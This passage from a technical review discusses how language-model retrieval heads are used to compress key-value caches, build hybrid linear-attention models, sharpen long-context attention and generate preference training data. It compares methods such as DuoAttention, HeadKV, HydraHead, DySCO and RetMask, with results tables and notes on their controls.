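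The similarity also dropped sharply as Bali and colleagues lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. Part of this drop probably comes from the first token, which can attend only to itself. Its row of the attention pattern is therefore identical in every head, and that row is one of five in the shortest prompts but one of fifty in the longest.

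## Treating heads differently to save memory or improve retrieval

If only some heads need distant text, and those heads keep their roles, a model could store the whole text for them and very little for the rest. Several methods rely on this, so their results are also evidence about whether the roles are real and stable. That evidence needs good controls, because a method can succeed for reasons unrelated to specialisation. For example, most of the stored text may be unnecessary for any head, or extra training may help no matter which heads it targets.

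### Two kinds of cache

*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) classifies a head as a retrieval head if the model's output changes substantially when that head can attend only to the first tokens and the most recent ones. All other heads count as local.

1. Give each key-value head a gate α between 0 and 1, starting at 1, and mix two versions of its output: output = α × (attention to the whole text) + (1 − α) × (attention to first and recent tokens).
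2. Hide ten random strings of 32 words each in a long text and have the model repeat them.
3. Train only the gates, for 2,000 steps. The loss measures how far the model's final state differs from that of the unrestricted model while it repeats the strings. A penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the gates pushes each gate towards zero unless the head needs distant text.
4. Keep full attention for a chosen share of heads, those with the highest gates, and restrict the others.

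A retrieval head then stores every token. In the long-text tests, a local head stored only the first 64 tokens and the last 256, or 0.3% of a 100,000-token text.

The table compares average scores on LongBench, a collection of 21 long-text tasks. StreamingLLM had the same total cache but restricted every head the same way.

| Model | Heads with a full cache | Largest memory saving | Full attention | DuoAttention | StreamingLLM |
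|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (32K) | 25% | 2.55 times | 37.5 | 34.5 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3-8B (1M) | 50% | 1.67 times | 40.1 | 40.2 | 32.3 |

Llama-3-8B probably needs more full caches because four query heads share each one, so a single retrieval head makes the whole group keep everything.

The comparison with StreamingLLM shows that it is better to keep the whole context for some heads than a small part of it for all of them. In a preliminary experiment, restricting the retrieval heads severely damaged the model's ability to find a hidden string, while restricting the local heads had almost no effect. In Mistral-7B, choosing heads by their attention weights on the same kind of data worked much worse than training the gates.

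The average for Llama-3-8B was unchanged, but scores on some tasks fell. Scores on two code-completion tasks rose by 6 and 7 points, while the average over the other tasks fell from 40.2 to 39.7. On one of the code-completion tasks, all three rival compression methods also beat full attention, so that gain probably has little to do with retrieval heads. On LSHT, a Chinese news classification task, the score fell from 38 to 30.

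With only a quarter of its heads unrestricted, Llama-2-7B lost 9 points on summarising dialogues and more than 8 on one set of questions about documents. Repeating ten strings tests only literal recall, so the procedure could wrongly classify a head as local when it gathers information from many places without copying it.

In DuoAttention, Xiao and colleagues trained the gates on texts of at most 32,000 tokens, yet Llama-3-8B could still find needles in texts of about a million tokens with half of its key-value heads restricted. The heads needed for literal retrieval at a million tokens must therefore mostly be in the unrestricted half, which was chosen on much shorter texts. The result reveals little about how heads rank within that half, which is about ten times as large as the few per cent of heads that Wu and colleagues called retrieval heads.

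### Graded budgets

DuoAttention gives each head either everything or almost nothing. Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Heads Matter*, propose HeadKV, which gives more important heads more space:

tokens kept by a head = (b − b/β) + S × (b/β) × number of heads

Here b is the average budget per head, S is the head's share of the total importance, and β sets how much of the budget goes into a shared pool. With 1,024 heads, b = 128 and β = 2, every head keeps at least 64 tokens, and a head with 1% of the total importance keeps another 655. Each head fills its budget with the tokens that the last eight tokens of the prompt attend to most, so even the most important heads discard most of a long text.

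Copy scores are too coarse for this purpose, because nearly 70% of heads score zero. Fu and colleagues instead add up the attention weight a head gives to the right answer. They also use needles that require some reasoning, such as working out which of two people is younger and then looking up that person's favourite thing.

The table gives average scores on six question-answering tasks with an average budget of 128 tokens per head, about 1.5% of the average text.

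| How the budget is divided | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 32.9 | 33.0 |
| Equally (SnapKV) | 26.4 | 26.7 |
| By copy score | 30.4 | 31.0 |
| By new score, ordinary needles | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| By new score, reasoning needles | 32.0 | 31.4 |

The comparison between equal division and division by copy score is the most informative, because both store the same number of tokens and select them in the same way. The gain of about four points therefore comes from how the budget is divided between heads. Copy scores evidently identify heads that need more of the text. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because Fu and colleagues tried eight values of β and reported the best result.

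HeadKV's advantage is less consistent when the model must combine several facts from a longer text. On BABILong at 32,000 tokens, Mistral scored 31.8 without compression, 30.2 with budgets based on copy scores, 29.0 with equal budgets and 28.8 with budgets based on the reasoning needles. The reasoning needles therefore no longer helped at this length.

Needle tests can also miss heads that matter for long chains of reasoning. *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find the heads whose caches a model needs to reason well. Compressing the other heads' caches reduced total cache size by 20 to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. The important heads kept the chain of reasoning consistent and were distinct from retrieval heads, so a method that sorts heads only by retrieval could restrict heads that a reasoning model needs.

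### Linear attention for most heads

HydraHead, which Tan and colleagues introduced in June 2026, replaces full attention in most heads with linear attention, whose fixed-size state doesn't grow with the text. They chose the heads that keep full attention by patching Qwen3-1.7B, which has 448 heads. In each pair of prompts, only the needle's value differed. They replaced one head's output with its output from the other prompt and measured

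importance = (m − m_patched) / (m − m_other)

where m is the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong answer, and m_other is that gap in the run on the other prompt. They held the attention outputs of later layers fixed so that backup heads could not compensate. They also traced which earlier heads supply information to the important ones, and combined the result with a similar score for general ability. After replacing the other heads, they trained the model to imitate the original and then trained it further on longer texts.

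Controls are essential because the new linear heads could learn to take over lost functions during this training. The table shows needle accuracy, in per cent, for five ways of choosing which quarter of the heads keeps full attention.

| Heads that keep full attention | One needle, 16K–32K | One needle, 64K–256K | Several needles, 64K–256K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6 | 62.6 | 13.7 |
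| Random within each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 17.4 |
| Random across the network | 59.4 | 33.0 | 5.3 |
| Most important within each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 16.0 |
| Most important across the network | 98.7 | 81.7 | 25.9 |

Choosing the most important heads across the whole network clearly worked best, so the heads' original roles still mattered after training. But when every layer kept the same number of full heads, the important heads did no better than random ones on texts of 64,000 tokens or more. Much of the benefit at those lengths may therefore come from giving some layers more full heads than others. One could test this by keeping the same number of full heads in each layer as the best version but choosing the heads at random.

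Tan and colleagues also compared HydraHead with a layer-wise hybrid, which assigns whole layers to one type of attention. HydraHead had seven linear-attention heads for every full-attention head, while the layer-wise model had three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Averaged over needle tests from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens, HydraHead scored 54.3% and the layer-wise model 55.6%. On four harder benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and programming, HydraHead averaged 29.5% and the layer-wise model 19.8%.

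HydraHead thus nearly matched the layer-wise model's retrieval with half the share of full attention. But the two models used different kinds of linear attention, and a layer-wise version with HydraHead's kind did far worse. HydraHead also saves less memory than expected from the ratio. At 3:1, its cache was 35% of the original size, compared with 25% for the layer-wise model, probably because heads that share keys and values can't always discard them separately.

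At the 7:1 ratio, HydraHead also did better when it guaranteed at least one full head in every layer instead of relying on the importance ranking alone. This raised its success rate at finding single needles in texts of 64,000 tokens or more from 58% to 81%.

After training on 15 billion tokens, HydraHead beat Qwen3-1.7B by more than 69% on needle tests at 512,000 tokens and approached Qwen3.5-2B, a newer model of similar size. The 69% is probably percentage points, because the original Qwen3-1.7B already scored zero at 128,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, HydraHead scored 94.5% with one needle and 52.7% with several.

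These long-range results are weaker evidence about head roles than the comparison of selection methods, because Tan and colleagues also removed rotary encoding from the full-attention heads and scaled those heads' queries with the logarithm of the length. In an early version with the same head positions in every layer, these two changes raised single-needle accuracy at 64,000 tokens and above from 3% to 41%.

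### Which heads matter more as the text grows

HydraHead includes an analysis close to the missing experiment on whether heads keep their roles at different context lengths. Tan and colleagues ranked the heads of Qwen3-1.7B at several context lengths and compared each ranking with the one at 16,000 tokens. The top 32 heads were largely the same, but their order shifted at intermediate lengths.

They also mapped all 448 heads, marking whether each head's importance rises or falls with length. Averaged over lengths, 29 heads (6.5%) had an importance of at least 0.01, while 407 were below 0.005. The important heads were scattered, and ten layers contained both an important head and several that seemed replaceable.

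A fixed list of full-attention heads can therefore work at several lengths, even though individual heads gain or lose importance. Graded memory budgets are more vulnerable because the share each head should get may change with length. The evidence comes from needle-in-a-haystack tests on one small model at lengths up to 16,000 tokens, so it doesn't show what happens at 100,000 or a million.

Knocking out about 1% of heads, starting with the most important, reduced accuracy on the needle test from nearly perfect to a small fraction, while knocking out the same number of random heads had little effect. Yet keeping full attention in only 10% of heads, more than the 6.5% marked as important, still noticeably weakened the model, so it evidently needs other heads besides those essential to the needle test.

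### Letting retrieval heads guide the others

*DySCO* (February 2026) uses retrieval heads to direct the attention of all heads, instead of restricting unimportant ones. The idea comes from a test in which Qwen3-8B had to follow a path through a list of links. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on individual steps fell from over 90% to about 20%. The QR heads (chosen by their attention from the question) still ranked the right link in the top 5% at most steps, but the weight they gave it dropped sharply.

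The ranking held up better than the weight, as expected under dilution. But the top 5% is a lenient criterion, since it would include 50 of 1,000 links.

For each new token, DySCO does the following:

1. It runs the model up to the middle layers and averages the attention weights of the chosen QR heads. It blends this average with the one from the previous step, which counts for 40%.
2. It selects the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% or 97.5% of the averaged weight, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.
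3. It adds ln β to the scores of these tokens in every head, with β above 1, and runs the whole model to generate the token.

If a head originally gave the selected tokens a total weight W, their new total is

βW / (1 + (β − 1)W)

With β = 3, for example, a head that placed 2% of its attention on these tokens now places about 6% there, and a head that placed 90% now places 96%. The method therefore has its largest relative effect on heads that had placed little attention on those tokens.

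The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy in per cent, with two controls. One used random heads to select the tokens, and the other selected the tokens at the start and never updated them.

| Method | Following links, 16K | LongBench v2, 64K | Multiple choice, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 19 | 43.4 | 61 |
| DySCO | 33 | 51.2 | 66 |
| Random heads | 20 | 47.0 | 63 |
| Fixed selection | 23 | 47.5 | 64 |

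On the link task, almost all of the gain depended on using the right heads. On the other two tasks, random heads gave nearly half the gain, so part of that improvement doesn't require specialised heads. Fixing the selection of tokens gave weaker results, which shows that the relevant tokens change as the model writes. Sharpening all attention scores equally, without selecting tokens, reached 25% on the link task.

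At 128,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's scores by 3.5 points on MRCR, 6.7 on LongBench v2 and 3.5 on CLIPPER. The researchers tuned the method on MRCR, so the other two results are better evidence. They identified the QR heads using a different dataset of questions, which suggests that the heads play the same role across tasks. Each generated token takes about 60% more computation, but total computation rises by only about 4 to 6% when the model writes 8,000 tokens after reading 128,000.

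The method helps much less when a model must find many facts in sequence and usually misses each one. On the link task at 32,000 tokens, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 1% to 2%, although it raised the larger Qwen3-32B's from 21% to 33%. If each of four steps succeeds 20% of the time, doubling that rate to 40% would still let the model complete only 2.6% of paths.

### Training against a copy without retrieval heads

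Ma and Okazaki use retrieval heads to create training data. In their method, RetMask, a model answers ordinary chat requests twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads masked. They then train the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the normal answer relative to the other, compared with the model before training.

The rejected answers could also come from other sources, which gives several controls. The table shows average scores on HELMET at 128,000 tokens.

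| Source of the rejected answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.4 | 44.7 |
| Retrieval heads masked | 48.7 | 45.6 |
| Random heads masked | 47.0 | 45.9 |
| Only other heads masked | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| A smaller model | 47.5 | 45.5 |

In Llama, masking retrieval heads gave a gain of 2.3 points, while masking other heads gave 0.8, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on the choice of heads. Masking retrieval heads raised the score for ranking passages from 13.7 to 18.2, whereas masking other heads lowered it to 11.4. The score for writing answers with citations rose from 3.1 to 5.3, which is still very low. Summarisation gained the most points, from 27.8 to 33.5, but masking other heads raised it to 34.6, so that gain didn't depend on choosing retrieval heads. Simple recall was already at 95% and barely changed.

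In Qwen3-8B, the choice of heads made no clear difference at 128,000 tokens, although masking random heads lowered the scores at all four shorter lengths. The comparison favoured masking retrieval heads more clearly in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct at 64,000 tokens, where masking them raised the score from 25.0 to 25.6 and masking other heads lowered it to 23.2. Ma and Okazaki found that models gained more when their retrieval scores were concentrated in fewer heads. This may be because masking the top heads removes more of the retrieval ability in such models, but they tested only four models.

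RetMask also did better than LongReward, in which another AI model judges the answers, but RetMask used 294,000 training examples to LongReward's 10,000. When both used the same number of examples, RetMask led by only 0.2 points at 128,000 tokens and was slightly behind at 64,000.

The training requests averaged only 64 tokens and the answers 495, yet performance improved at 128,000 tokens. We would expect this if the same heads retrieve from short and long texts. But the versions trained with random heads masked also improved at 128,000 tokens, so training on short texts can help with long ones even when it doesn't target retrieval heads.
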